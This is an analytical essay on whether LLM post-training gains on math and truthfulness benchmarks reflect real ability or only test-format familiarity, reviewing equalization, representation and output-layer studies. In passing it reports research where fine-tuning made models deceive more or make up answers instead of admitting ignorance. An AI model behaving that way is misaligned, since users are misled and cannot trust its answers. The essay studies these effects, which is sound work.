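Many of the mathematics tests on which developers report the largest gains from post-training lack the necessary training data. For these, Wang and Heckel used their two-stage alternative, which needs only one labelled example. The second stage uses majority voting on the test's own questions. The model answers each question 32 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.

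Both stages use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. In its original form, answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets this "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 20 of the 32 answers are "12" and the rest are all different. The mean reward is 0.625, so each "12" gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each other answer about −1.29. With enough training, the model will answer "12" almost every time.

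Wang and Heckel report the average accuracy over 32 answers. If a model answers "12" in 20 of them and "12" is correct, the second stage raises its score on the question from 62.5% to nearly 100%. If "12" is wrong, the score falls to almost zero. The second stage therefore moves a model's average accuracy towards the accuracy of its most common answers.

They applied this to the Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and to versions that Qwen's developers and several research groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The tests were MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and OlympiadBench. The labelled example was a problem of the lowest difficulty for MATH500 and a question from the 2023 competition for AIME.

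According to the scores in earlier papers, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model led their base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had gone through both stages, the lead almost vanished, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions. The average gap was also small for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and on the other tests.

A pair based on Llama 3.2 3B, with Oat-Zero-3B as the fine-tuned version, shows where such a change comes from. The scores before training come from an earlier paper, and Wang and Heckel measured the scores after training themselves.

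| Llama 3.2 3B pair | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.52% | 0.1% | 9.59% |
| Fine-tuned version | 50.0% | 46.27% | 14.7% | 12.53% |
| Gap in points | 49.4 | 5.75 | 14.6 | 2.94 |

The base model's first MATH500 score amounts to solving three of the 500 problems. The model later reached 40.52% with only one correct answer from outside. That answer could not have taught it much mathematics, so most of what it needed must have come from its pretraining.

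DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead over its Qwen base model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, a process known as distillation. Wang and Heckel suggest that distillation can add reasoning ability that equal training doesn't cancel out. The result also shows that their method doesn't bring every model to the same level. The lead may be larger than they measured, because they limited each answer to 3,072 tokens and models of this kind tend to write long solutions.

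Post-trained models can also benefit from the training. MedGemma-3-4B-it, an instruction-tuned medical model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86% on Wang and Heckel's clinical benchmark after training on one labelled case for each of the four diagnoses. Its score as released had understated its ability, as had those of the instruct models on NQ-Open.

### What else can close a gap

Wang and Heckel conclude that the base and fine-tuned models have largely similar reasoning abilities, and that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. Their results fit this conclusion, but the gaps could also have closed for other reasons.

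The size of the original gap is the least certain part, because the papers that supplied the direct scores may have used different prompts, limits on answer length and sampling settings from Wang and Heckel's. Some of the drop from 27 points to almost nothing could therefore come from the change of set-up. Running every model through the new set-up before the extra training, as well as after it, would show how much. Wang and Heckel measured all the scores after training themselves, so the finding that the models end up close together would stand even if the 27-point figure were wrong.

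In the Llama pair, the gap narrowed partly because the fine-tuned model got worse. On MATH500, the base model gained 39.9 points and the fine-tuned model lost 3.7. On OlympiadBench, the base model gained 9.5 points and the fine-tuned model lost 2.2, so the loss accounts for nearly a fifth of the change in the gap. These losses may only reflect the new set-up, or the extra training may have harmed a model that had already had plenty of reinforcement learning.

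One way to allow for this is to follow Zhang and colleagues and let the fine-tuned model keep its original scores. Its lead would then be 9.5 points on MATH500 and 5.1 on OlympiadBench. Even by this stricter measure, equal training removes about four fifths of the gap on MATH500 and two thirds of the gap on OlympiadBench.

#### Format, consistency and reasoning

The base model's gain is harder to explain. Much of it probably came from learning the test format, because a model that solves three problems out of 500 and later about 200 must at first have been failing at something more basic than mathematics. But a reward for agreement can also improve a model in other ways.

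Wang and Heckel tested the two training stages separately and together with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500. Training on the questions with majority voting raised accuracy more than training on the single labelled example, and using both raised it most. If the model had lacked only the format, the labelled example should have supplied most of the gain by itself. This suggests that majority voting adds something besides the format, although a single example may also be too little to teach the format for every kind of problem. Wang and Heckel note that models often overfit to the single example.

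The extra gain may come from greater consistency. A model that already gets the right answer in 20 of 32 attempts can learn to give it every time without learning any new mathematics. Yue and colleagues, whose 2025 work Wang and Heckel cite, argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards similarly improves how a model samples its answers without introducing new patterns of reasoning. If this is right, part of the fine-tuned models' original lead was consistency, which the majority-vote training also gave the base model.

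On this account, at least part of the lead would matter outside the test, because a model that is right every time is more useful than one that is right 20 times out of 32. The lead still wouldn't show that the fine-tuned model can solve problems that its base model can't.

Wang and Heckel's split-half check on MATH500 makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. It can't separate familiarity with the format from better reasoning or greater consistency, because all three would carry over to unseen problems.

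#### When training without answers works

Research on reinforcement learning gives some support to the view that the base models already had the ability. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined claims that models can learn from a single example or from inaccurate rewards. Wang and Heckel's method relies on both, and its rewards are sometimes inaccurate because the most common answer can be wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that the deciding factor is whether the pretrained model is already strong at the task, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. On harder tasks these techniques produce little learning, while standard reinforcement learning still works.

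A model can have a high pass@k but a low average score. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. So a base model that improves greatly under Wang and Heckel's method could probably already find many of the right answers, even if it rarely gave them.

The same finding makes it harder to interpret a gap that remains after training. The base model may lack the ability, or it may be too weak at the task for this kind of training to help. In the second case, training on correct answers might have closed the gap.

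Majority voting can also reward a model for wrong answers. Yu, He and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that most errors in the reward come from answers with medium agreement, and that comparing answers within a group can amplify these errors. The advantage formula shows how this could happen. When 30 of 32 answers agree, each gets an advantage of 0.26, but when only 14 agree, each gets 1.13. An uncertain majority therefore has a larger effect on the model per answer, although it is more likely to be wrong. A base model's answers probably agree less often than those of its fine-tuned version, so these errors may limit its improvement more and leave a gap between the two that doesn't reflect ability.

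#### Limits of the tests

Two models can also look equal because the test can't distinguish them, for example when both solve nearly every problem. This doesn't apply to the Llama pair, which scored 41% and 46% after training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's continuing lead shows that the Qwen base model also had room to improve.

The small size of some tests is a bigger worry. Each AIME competition has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and a real difference of several points could easily go unnoticed. MATH500 is more precise because it has 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between the two Llama scores is at most about 3 points, so the remaining 5.75-point gap may well be a real advantage for the fine-tuned model.

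### Training data that teaches more than the format

Wang and Heckel found that the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four public datasets was used for supervised equalization. Its scores on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench also varied substantially. With their own method, changing the labelled example changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

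A swing of 16 points is nearly three times the gap that remained in the Llama pair, so a poor choice of data could easily change the conclusion about a base model. However, that swing was in one model's score. In a real comparison, both models would train on the same data, and some of the effect would cancel out. It would not cancel out completely if, for instance, the fine-tuned version had already been trained on similar problems and the base model had not. Wang and Heckel didn't measure how much the gap between two models depends on the dataset.

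DeepSeek-R1-Distill's result suggests another problem with such data. One of the four datasets, AM-DeepSeek-Distilled, consists of distilled solutions, as its name indicates, and this kind of material seems to have given DeepSeek-R1-Distill its lasting advantage. Training a base model on such solutions could improve its reasoning as well as its familiarity with the format. If the gap then closed, the base model might have caught up by learning the reasoning its fine-tuned version had learned earlier, in which case the fine-tuned version's lead would have reflected a real difference in reasoning.

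Majority voting largely avoids this, because after the one labelled example the model learns only from its own answers. Its scores also vary much less between runs, but they could still be biased, so their stability doesn't show that the method removes differences in format familiarity while preserving differences in ability.

### Comparing knowledge inside the models

All these comparisons depend on the answers a model gives. Its internal states provide a partly independent check, since a model may represent a fact even if it answers in the wrong form. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruct versions and with copies that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

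To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four labelled examples, the model had to say whether the statement was true or false. While the model processed the false statement, the researchers replaced its internal state at one word and one layer with the state from the true statement. They then recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE":

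M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A high value means the replaced state carried information about the fact. Repeating this for every word and layer gives a map of where the model stores the fact.

The maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama were almost identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. One set came from the data used to fine-tune the supervised copy, and the correlation between that copy's map and the base model's was still 0.997, so the result also holds for facts that appeared in post-training.

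These correlations show that the most important places are the same in both models, but not whether a fact is stored equally strongly in both, because Du and colleagues scaled each map to its own range and set values in the lower half of that range to zero before comparing them. The statements were also simple, and most of the facts were probably already stored in both models. Post-training could add thousands of obscure facts to a model without changing these maps.

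The researchers also moved internal states from one model to the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-trained models can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use. The experiment can't determine whether these new representations contain new knowledge or the same knowledge in another form.

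A further measurement doesn't need the model to answer at all. Du and colleagues averaged a model's internal states over true statements and over false ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

truthfulness direction = mean state for true statements − mean state for false statements

This direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and researchers could use the base model's direction to influence the post-trained model. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two models. For simple facts, these results fit the view that post-training changes how a model responds more than which statements it represents as true. They don't cover the multi-step reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead.

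## What counts as format when the test is of truthfulness

If post-training mostly changes how a model responds, its effect on a truthfulness test is harder to interpret than its effect on a mathematics test, because form and content are harder to separate. On GSM8K, the form is written working that ends in a number, and this is easy to tell apart from whether the number is right, though practice may improve both. TruthfulQA requires a model to give the true answer even when people usually write something else. Choosing the true answer over the usual one could be part of the test's form, which any model might pick up from examples, or it could be the trait the test measures.

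The usual rule for choosing training data doesn't settle what counts as format in TruthfulQA. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude from their HellaSwag result that the data should resemble the test task but need not closely resemble the test set. TruthfulQA's task could be described as "answer a short question in a full sentence" or as "give the literal truth about something many people get wrong", and these descriptions call for different training data.

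### Two readings of the task

On the format reading, literal truth is a convention of the test. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so they mark "Libras have friendly personalities" as false. A base model has no way to infer that this standard applies. Asked why foxes should not eat grapes, GPT-3 answered that they are too sour, which fits Aesop's fable but not real foxes. It also described a monkey's paw as a talisman that grants wishes, as in a well-known horror story. These answers may not reflect false beliefs. On this reading, a fair tester teaches both models the convention before testing them.

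If truthfulness is understood as a trait, it is the tendency to prefer the truth to a popular falsehood without being asked to take special care. Someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack won't first explain that they want the literal truth. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help. If a model repeats myths unless a tester has prepared it, preparing it hides a fault that its users would encounter.

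Lin and colleagues lean towards the trait reading. They suspect that a model's score when it is given worked examples from the test would overstate its truthfulness on real-world tasks. They also propose making models more truthful by fine-tuning them on examples that demonstrate truthfulness. A tester who follows the format reading would use the same kind of examples only to prepare a base model for the test.

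A serious objection to equalization is that if developers make a model more truthful by training it on truthful answers, a tester who also gives the base model truthful answers removes the effect the test was meant to measure. A vaccine trial would fail in the same way if the researchers vaccinated the control group.

The objection has less force for mathematics, because mathematical skill is an ability, whereas truthfulness, in this sense, is a tendency. Practice can raise a model's mathematics score only as far as its ability allows, so the score after practice still reflects that ability. On a truthfulness test, two models can know the same answer and differ only in what they say by default, and training can change that default directly. A model's potential, as Zhang and colleagues call it, is therefore a less useful measure of truthfulness, since many models could probably become truthful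 with enough training, whether or not they are truthful now.

If base models lack only the convention, stating it in the prompt should fix most of their errors. The "helpful" prompt given to GPT-3 includes the convention, but it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by only about three points. This is some evidence against attributing the errors to unfamiliarity with the format, but it is not decisive, because GPT-3, a base model from 2020, was also poor at following instructions.

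An early Anthropic model is harder to classify. Its developers used context distillation to train it to behave as if a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Lin and colleagues report that without this step, larger versions did worse on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, as with GPT-3. With it, scores rose again with size among the largest versions. A supporter of the format reading could say that the developers had built the test's instructions into the model, to which a supporter of the trait reading could reply that the model now tends towards the truth without being asked, which is what users need.

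Whether a false answer reflects the format or a lack of truthfulness may depend on the question. Lin and colleagues set apart four categories (fiction, proverbs, myths and fairytales, and subjective questions) because false answers there are very unlikely to fool anyone. Format is a convincing explanation for false answers in these categories, but much less so in health or law, where the asker almost certainly wants to know about the real world. GPT-3 also did poorly on those practical questions, so dropping the four categories would still leave many false answers to explain. Testers who reported the two groups separately would not have to choose one explanation for the whole test.

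### Knowledge, preference for the truth and format

A third factor in the illustrative model shows how much depends on this choice. As before, *K* is the share of questions whose answer a model knows. *T* is the share of those known items where it prefers the truth to a popular falsehood, and *F* is now the share of the resulting answers that it gives in a form the scorer accepts. For open answers, where there are no options to guess from:

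truthful answers = K · T · F

The numbers below are again invented.

| Model | K | T | F | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 21.0% |
| Base model after training that raises F | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 39.9% |
| Base model after training that raises F and T | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 59.9% |
| Post-trained model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 59.9% |

The post-trained model starts 38.9 points ahead. Equalizing *F* alone reduces the lead to 20 points, and training data that also raises *T* to 0.90 eliminates it. Two testers could therefore equalize the same pair of models and disagree about whether about half of the original lead was real or none of it was.

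As in the two-factor model, the way the lead divides depends on which factor changes first, and here the difference is much larger:

| Order of the changes | Points due to F | Points due to T |
|---|---|---|
| F first, then T | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| T first, then F | 28.4 | 10.5 |

Equalizing the format corresponds to changing *F* first, which attributes the larger amount to truthfulness. That is reasonable if the question is how the models would differ once both can answer properly, but other splits are defensible too.

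Ratios avoid the problem. The post-trained model gives 2.85 times as many truthful answers, which is a factor of 1.9 through *F* multiplied by a factor of 1.5 through *T*, in either order. This works only if the factors multiply, and in a real model they may not be independent.

#### Estimating T without extra training

Lin and colleagues' control questions, which keep the form of a TruthfulQA question but remove the myth, can be used to estimate *T* separately. Because these questions involve no popular falsehood, *T* should be close to 1, which makes the score about *K*·*F*. In the example, the base model would score 35.0% on the control questions and the post-trained model 66.5%. Dividing each model's main score by its control score gives a *T* of 0.60 for the base model and 0.90 for the post-trained model.

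In practice, control questions are mostly easier than the originals, so a model will answer more of them correctly and the division will give too low a value for *T*. If the controls are easier by the same factor for both models, the error cancels in the comparison and the ratio of 1.5 is still correct. The method also assumes that a model handles the form equally well on both kinds of question.

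#### Declining to answer

The formula counts only answers that are both true and informative. If "I have no comment" also counted, the base model could decline half the questions at random and score 50% plus half of 21.0%, or 60.5%. That would put it ahead of the post-trained model without any change in *K*, *T* or *F*.

UnifiedQA, which was fine-tuned on question-answering tasks, is an example of this risk. Its largest version gave 54.0% true answers, compared with 20.4% for the largest GPT-3 under the default prompt. But only 64.5% of its answers were informative, compared with 97.6% for GPT-3, and the share that were both true and informative was nearly the same, at 19.1% for UnifiedQA and 18.2% for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues think UnifiedQA's answers were less informative probably because it was trained on a different format. The two models differ in much more than fine-tuning, so the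 comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Still, anyone who looked only at the truth score would have concluded that UnifiedQA was much more truthful.

### Choosing the training data

A tester has to decide which differences between the pretrained and fine-tuned models the training examples should remove. Examples about plain facts are meant to change only a model's familiarity with the format. Examples that give truthful answers to questions about misconceptions also change its tendency to answer truthfully. Examples with shuffled answers keep the correct form but carry no useful information about the world.

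#### Plain facts

Examples of this kind use questions with no popular wrong answer, such as how a telescope works. They teach a base model to reply in a full sentence and stop, without giving it practice at rejecting myths. This suits the trait reading, because any difference in *T* should remain after the training.

The facts in fine-tuning answers can themselves cause problems if a model doesn't already know them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of limiting fine-tuning answers to what the base model knows, using Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. This limit could reduce made-up facts while largely preserving the models' general capabilities. Keeping only the claims that the base model could recall consistently gave the best factual accuracy. It also improved how the models declined questions on UnknownBench, a test of questions that a model should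 not try to answer. Training on trivia chosen without regard to what the models know could therefore teach both models being compared to invent answers.

Becker and colleagues tailored the answers to one base model at a time. A tester who did that for each model in a comparison would give the models different training. It is better to use only facts that every compared model can already recall. For a base model and its own post-trained version, this should exclude few facts, since both learned most of what they know in the same pretraining.

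#### Misconceptions answered truthfully

These examples fit the format reading, under which both models should know before the test that it requires literally true answers. If the training works fully, any remaining gap should come from *K*. On the trait reading, that gap would not measure truthfulness, because the training would have equalized truthfulness too.

The training data can also mislead someone who accepts the format reading. If every training question contains a myth and every answer rejects it, a model can learn to contradict whatever a question suggests. This would raise its score even if it had not become better at choosing the truth. To prevent this, the tester should mix in popular beliefs that are true, such as that smoking causes cancer.

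Contamination is also a risk. TruthfulQA's source for the knuckle-cracking answer is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, an obvious place to look for training examples. A model trained on that list might learn some of the test's answers directly and appear to have a higher *T*.

#### Correct form with shuffled answers

If the answers in a training set are shuffled among the questions, a question about telescopes might be paired with the answer that the 1992 Olympics took place in Barcelona. The model sees the layout and the typical length of an answer without learning any new fact or seeing a myth corrected. But shuffling also teaches the model that an answer needn't fit its question, so it trains more than format. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answers in a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B did far worse than with no examples. In a multiple-choice test with lettered options, randomly assigned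 answers would train a model to give every letter the same probability.

Training on wrong answers may also do wider damage. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on bad examples, and scores on one measure of honesty fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with mistaken mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 with flawed medical answers. In a separate comparison, models trained on severely incorrect medical data had an overall deception rate of 34.46, against 22.16 for those trained on standard medical data. However, mistaken mathematics had the opposite effect on a disinformation measure.

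The wrong answers in those experiments were on topic, whereas shuffled answers are irrelevant, so the effects could differ. Even so, if shuffled training lowers a model's truthfulness score, a tester can't tell how much of the drop comes from lost truthfulness and how much from learning to ignore the question. It would be safer to train on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. Training on them teaches the model the format with few new facts, although it also gives the model practice at repeating what it has just read.

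### How retraining can wear away truthful habits

Fine-tuning a post-trained model on accurate facts can make it less honest. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several instruct models on ordinary question-answering datasets, including general factual and medical exam questions. The models became more likely to make up an answer when they should have admitted that they didn't know. A likely reason is that such datasets rarely show a model declining to answer.

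The models seem to have kept their ability to distinguish questions they could answer from those they couldn't. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the researchers trained simple classifiers to make this distinction from the original model's internal states. The classifiers still worked well on a version fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The fine-tuned version's honesty score also recovered substantially after only 60 steps of training on honesty examples.

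The recovery is weaker evidence than it first appears. Shi and colleagues used two measures. F1 combines how many unanswerable questions the model identifies with how often it is right when it calls a question unanswerable. The refusal difference is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. These are their results for the HotpotQA version on three tests, before and after the honesty training:

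| Test | F1 before | F1 after | Refusal difference before | Refusal difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5% | 68.6% | 23.3 points | 20.9 points |
| Non-existent Concepts | 35.5% | 68.3% | 13.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Refusal-inducing Natural Questions | 32.4% | 71.2% | 17.1 points | 32.5 points |

If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 67%. On the first two tests, F1 rose to about that level while the refusal difference fell, which suggests that the model was mostly refusing more questions whether or not they were answerable. It became clearly better at refusing the unanswerable ones only on the third test. The classifiers are therefore better evidence that the model's awareness remained.

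Plain-facts training can distort a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version, because only the post-trained model has such habits to lose. Suppose the training raises the base model's *F* to 0.95 but lowers the post-trained model's *T* from 0.90 to 0.75. The base model's score rises to 39.9%, while the post-trained model's falls from 59.9% to 49.9%. The gap is then 10 points instead of 20, so the training has removed half of a real difference in truthfulness by damaging the better model.

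A tester could guard against such losses by keeping a model's original score if fine-tuning doesn't improve it, which would restore the 20-point gap in this example. But this rule can fail when the same training also raises *F*. The score of a post-trained model that started with *F* at 0.70 would rise from 44.1% to 49.9% even though its *T* fell by the same amount, so the tester would keep the new score and miss the loss.

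Shi and colleagues tested whether models decline questions they can't answer, not whether they resist popular myths. Their results bear directly on TruthfulQA's truth score, which rewards declining, but only indirectly on *T*. Retraining might weaken one of these habits without affecting the other.

### A design with held-out categories

TruthfulQA is too small to supply the training data, since it has 817 questions and Zhang and colleagues required 1,000 training examples. None of the 24 benchmarks they chose tests truthfulness. Training on half of TruthfulQA would leave about 408 questions for testing, raising the standard error of a score near 50% from 1.7 to 2.5 points. Wang and Heckel's method needs no training set, but it could reward answers that repeat a myth.

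A tester would therefore have to write new examples. One possible study would go as follows:

1. Choose open model families that include the base model and, if possible, a saved version from each stage of post-training.
2. Write several thousand new questions about misconceptions, with true answers, and sort them into TruthfulQA's 38 categories. Remove anything that overlaps with the test, and add some popular beliefs that are true.
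3. Write a plain-facts set of the same size and style, using only facts that every compared model can recall. Put the same small share of unanswerable questions in both sets.
4. Divide the categories into five groups. For each group in turn, train copies of every model on examples from the other four, with a separate copy for each training set.
5. Score every model before and after training on the TruthfulQA questions in the held-out group. Also test it on control questions without myths, popular beliefs that are true, and unanswerable questions.

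With this rotation, all 817 questions can serve as test questions, and no model is tested on a category it has practised. A model that had only memorised corrections to health myths would gain little on questions about law. The standard error of the difference between two models would be at most about 2.5 points, so a 20-point gap would be easy to detect. Very small gaps would mean little anyway, since Lin and colleagues estimate that people would disagree with their judgements on 2–6% of questions.

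The tester should save each model at several points during training to see whether its score has levelled off and whether any truthful habits are fading. For the copies trained on plain facts, the tester should choose the learning rate by testing on other plain facts. Choosing the rate that gives the best score on misconceptions would favour a higher *T*, which this training is supposed to leave unchanged.

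If the post-trained model's own scores hold up, the lead that remains after each kind of training can be interpreted like this:

| Lead after plain facts | Lead after misconceptions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Gone | The original lead came from format |
| Remains | Gone | The post-trained model was more inclined to state the truth, and the base model could learn this from examples |
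| Remains | Remains | The post-trained model knows more, or has a habit that this training didn't teach the base model |

The two readings differ only on the middle row, where the base model either lacked preparation (the format reading) or was less truthful (the trait reading). The study can't show which is right, but it can measure how many points are in dispute.

The extra tests help check these explanations. A model that starts denying true popular beliefs has probably learned to contradict the question, so its gain on myths shouldn't count as truthfulness. If a post-trained model starts answering unanswerable questions after the plain-facts training, that training has weakened its habit of declining to answer them, and the remaining gap between it and the pretrained model probably understates the real difference.

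## What remains of the truthfulness gains

No published study appears to have fine-tuned base models and their post-trained versions on the same format-matched data and then measured their truthfulness. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) comes fairly close. It fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on questions about topics that TruthfulQA doesn't cover, and then tested the model on TruthfulQA. But it didn't give a base model the same training. The evidence on how much of a truthfulness gain would survive equal training is therefore indirect.

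### The size of the gains

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested four base models and their post-trained versions on TruthfulQA. They counted an answer only if it was both true and informative, so a model got no credit for declining to answer. Two Llama models fine-tuned as judges scored the answers.

Llama 2 7B rose from 34% in its base version to 68% in its chat version, and Llama 2 13B rose from 23% to 71%. Mistral 7B v0.3 went from 33% to 75%, and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters went from 40% to 74%. The average gain is 39.5 points. Chen and colleagues used only 100 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, but the gains are much larger than that.

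Even a large gain can come mostly from familiarity with the test format. In mathematics, the fine-tuned models that Wang and Heckel examined outscored their base model by an average of 27 points, but almost all of that lead disappeared after equal training.

Older comparisons are harder to use. Lin and colleagues list TruthfulQA results for InstructGPT and WebGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, but other groups ran those evaluations. Changing only the prompt shifted GPT-3's share of true answers by more than 45 points, so scores from different groups are a poor measure of what fine-tuning did.

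### Retraining only the output layer

Chen and colleagues asked how much of post-training's effect is superficial, meaning that it changes which words the model picks and not how it understands the text. They separated the two kinds of change by modifying only the last step of the base model's computation.

A language model passes text through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. An output layer, *W*, then turns *h* into a score for every token that could come next. The researchers left all the earlier layers as they were and added an adjustment, ΔW, to the output layer:

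token scores = (W + ΔW) · h

They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the chat model. The quantity they minimised is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = Σ KL(P of the chat model ‖ P of the base model with ΔW)

They used the chat model's probabilities rather than a new set of correct answers so that ΔW could pick up only what the chat model already had. For comparison, they tried URIAL (the prompt with rules and three examples) and fine-tuned each base model on the 1,000 general-purpose examples from LIMA. The table shows the share of answers that were true and informative.

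| Model | Base | Base with URIAL | Base fine-tuned on LIMA | Base with new output layer | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34% | 41% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 23% | 50% | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33% | 45% | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 40% | No result | 44% | 65% | 74% |

The new output layer recovers 78% of the two Llama models' combined gain on TruthfulQA, compared with 58% on GSM8K. It recovers the whole gain on a set of harmful requests, where the Llama 2 7B base model gave the most harmful kind of response 66% of the time, while the chat model and the base model with the new layer never did. There is no result for Qwen with the URIAL prompt because the model usually ended its answer immediately.

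In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. The new layer didn't make the model better at adding, but a change in wording can still improve the content of an answer, because once the model has written a better first step, it can read that step and build on it.

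With the new layer, gaps of 2, 16, 11 and 9 points remain on TruthfulQA. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is up to about 7 points, so only the 16-point gap for Llama 2 13B is clearly larger than noise. But all four gaps favour the post-trained model, so they are unlikely to all be due to chance. Chen and colleagues attribute them to better reasoning and use of context. This fits the donut problem, but all their worked examples are mathematics problems, so it is unclear what the chat models do better on TruthfulQA.

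#### Whether the new layer teaches format or truthfulness

The 78% may overstate the share of the truthfulness gain that comes from format. The training data for ΔW included 717 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and the remaining 100 made up the test. The base model was therefore trained to imitate a chat model's answers to questions about popular myths, which could make it favour true answers as well as answer in the right form. In the earlier three-factor model, the new layer may raise *T* along with *F*.

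An output layer is simple, but it can change the content of an answer as well as its style. It has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary, so it can learn to make "No" more likely and "Yes" less likely at the start of an answer. If the truthfulness direction that Du and colleagues found is still present in *h*, an output layer could use it to make the true answer more likely.

Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence at each position in the answer. The base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of the difference there but less of it later in the answer. They take this to mean that the early changes are superficial. That seems right for a mathematics problem, where the answer usually opens with something like "To find the total cost". But an answer to a TruthfulQA question is often a single sentence, and its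 first few words may already decide whether it repeats the myth.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for a format effect. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version to train an adjustment that uses only the base model's scores for its most likely next tokens, without access to *h*. Applying it to the 13-billion-parameter base model raised that model's score from 23% to 55%, as much as with its own output layer. An adjustment learned from a smaller model can't have given the larger one much new knowledge, so the larger model must already have had many of the right answers among its likely continuations. The adjustment could still have taught it a general habit, such as denying what a question suggests, which would raise the score on this test.

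The LIMA column comes closer to practice with format alone, because LIMA's examples are general answers to requests and don't concentrate on myths. Fine-tuning on them left gaps of 26, 20, 47 and 30 points. The Mistral result is probably not a fair one, since its GSM8K accuracy also collapsed, from 22.4% to 1.4%, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged the model. Without Mistral, these are the average leads of the post-trained models:

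| Preparation of the base model | Average remaining lead | Share of the original lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 points | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on LIMA | 25.3 points | 65% |
| New output layer, trained partly on TruthfulQA questions | 9.0 points | 23% |

About two thirds of the gain remains after general practice at answering, and about a quarter remains after practice that also demonstrates truthful answers. The 16 points between these two results are roughly the part of the gain in dispute between the format reading and the trait reading.

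Neither figure is a strict limit. LIMA's examples are a poor match for TruthfulQA's short answers, so better-matched examples about plain facts might close more of the gap. Training every layer on corrected myths might also close more of it than changing the output layer did. Only the base models received the extra preparation, whereas equalization would give it to both. Repeating the output-layer experiment with questions about plain facts in place of the 717 TruthfulQA questions would be an easy way to narrow the range.

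### When preference training lowers the score

Post-training doesn't always raise truthfulness scores. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B on about 100,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences in two separate ways, with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

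Li and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly because of the supervised stage. This figure is evidently relative, since they also describe a fall in the error rate on an ethics test from 56.8% to about 39% as a 31% improvement. A truthfulness score of 32% would therefore have fallen to about 24%, not 7%. Guessing among four or five options gives 20–25%, so these models' scores may have had little room to fall before reaching chance.

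Fine-tuning can also lower a score by making a model less familiar with the test format. The test listed numbered options and told the model to "repeat the correct answer based on known facts". Before any fine-tuning, the models repeated one of the options in 91.8% to 100% of their answers. Li and colleagues don't report this figure for the fine-tuned models, which had just trained on 100,000 conversational replies and may have been more likely to comment on the options than to repeat one. This would explain the whole fall in scores only if the share of usable answers dropped from an average of about 97% to about 73%. That would be a large drop, but Li and colleagues could have ruled it out by counting the usable answers after training.

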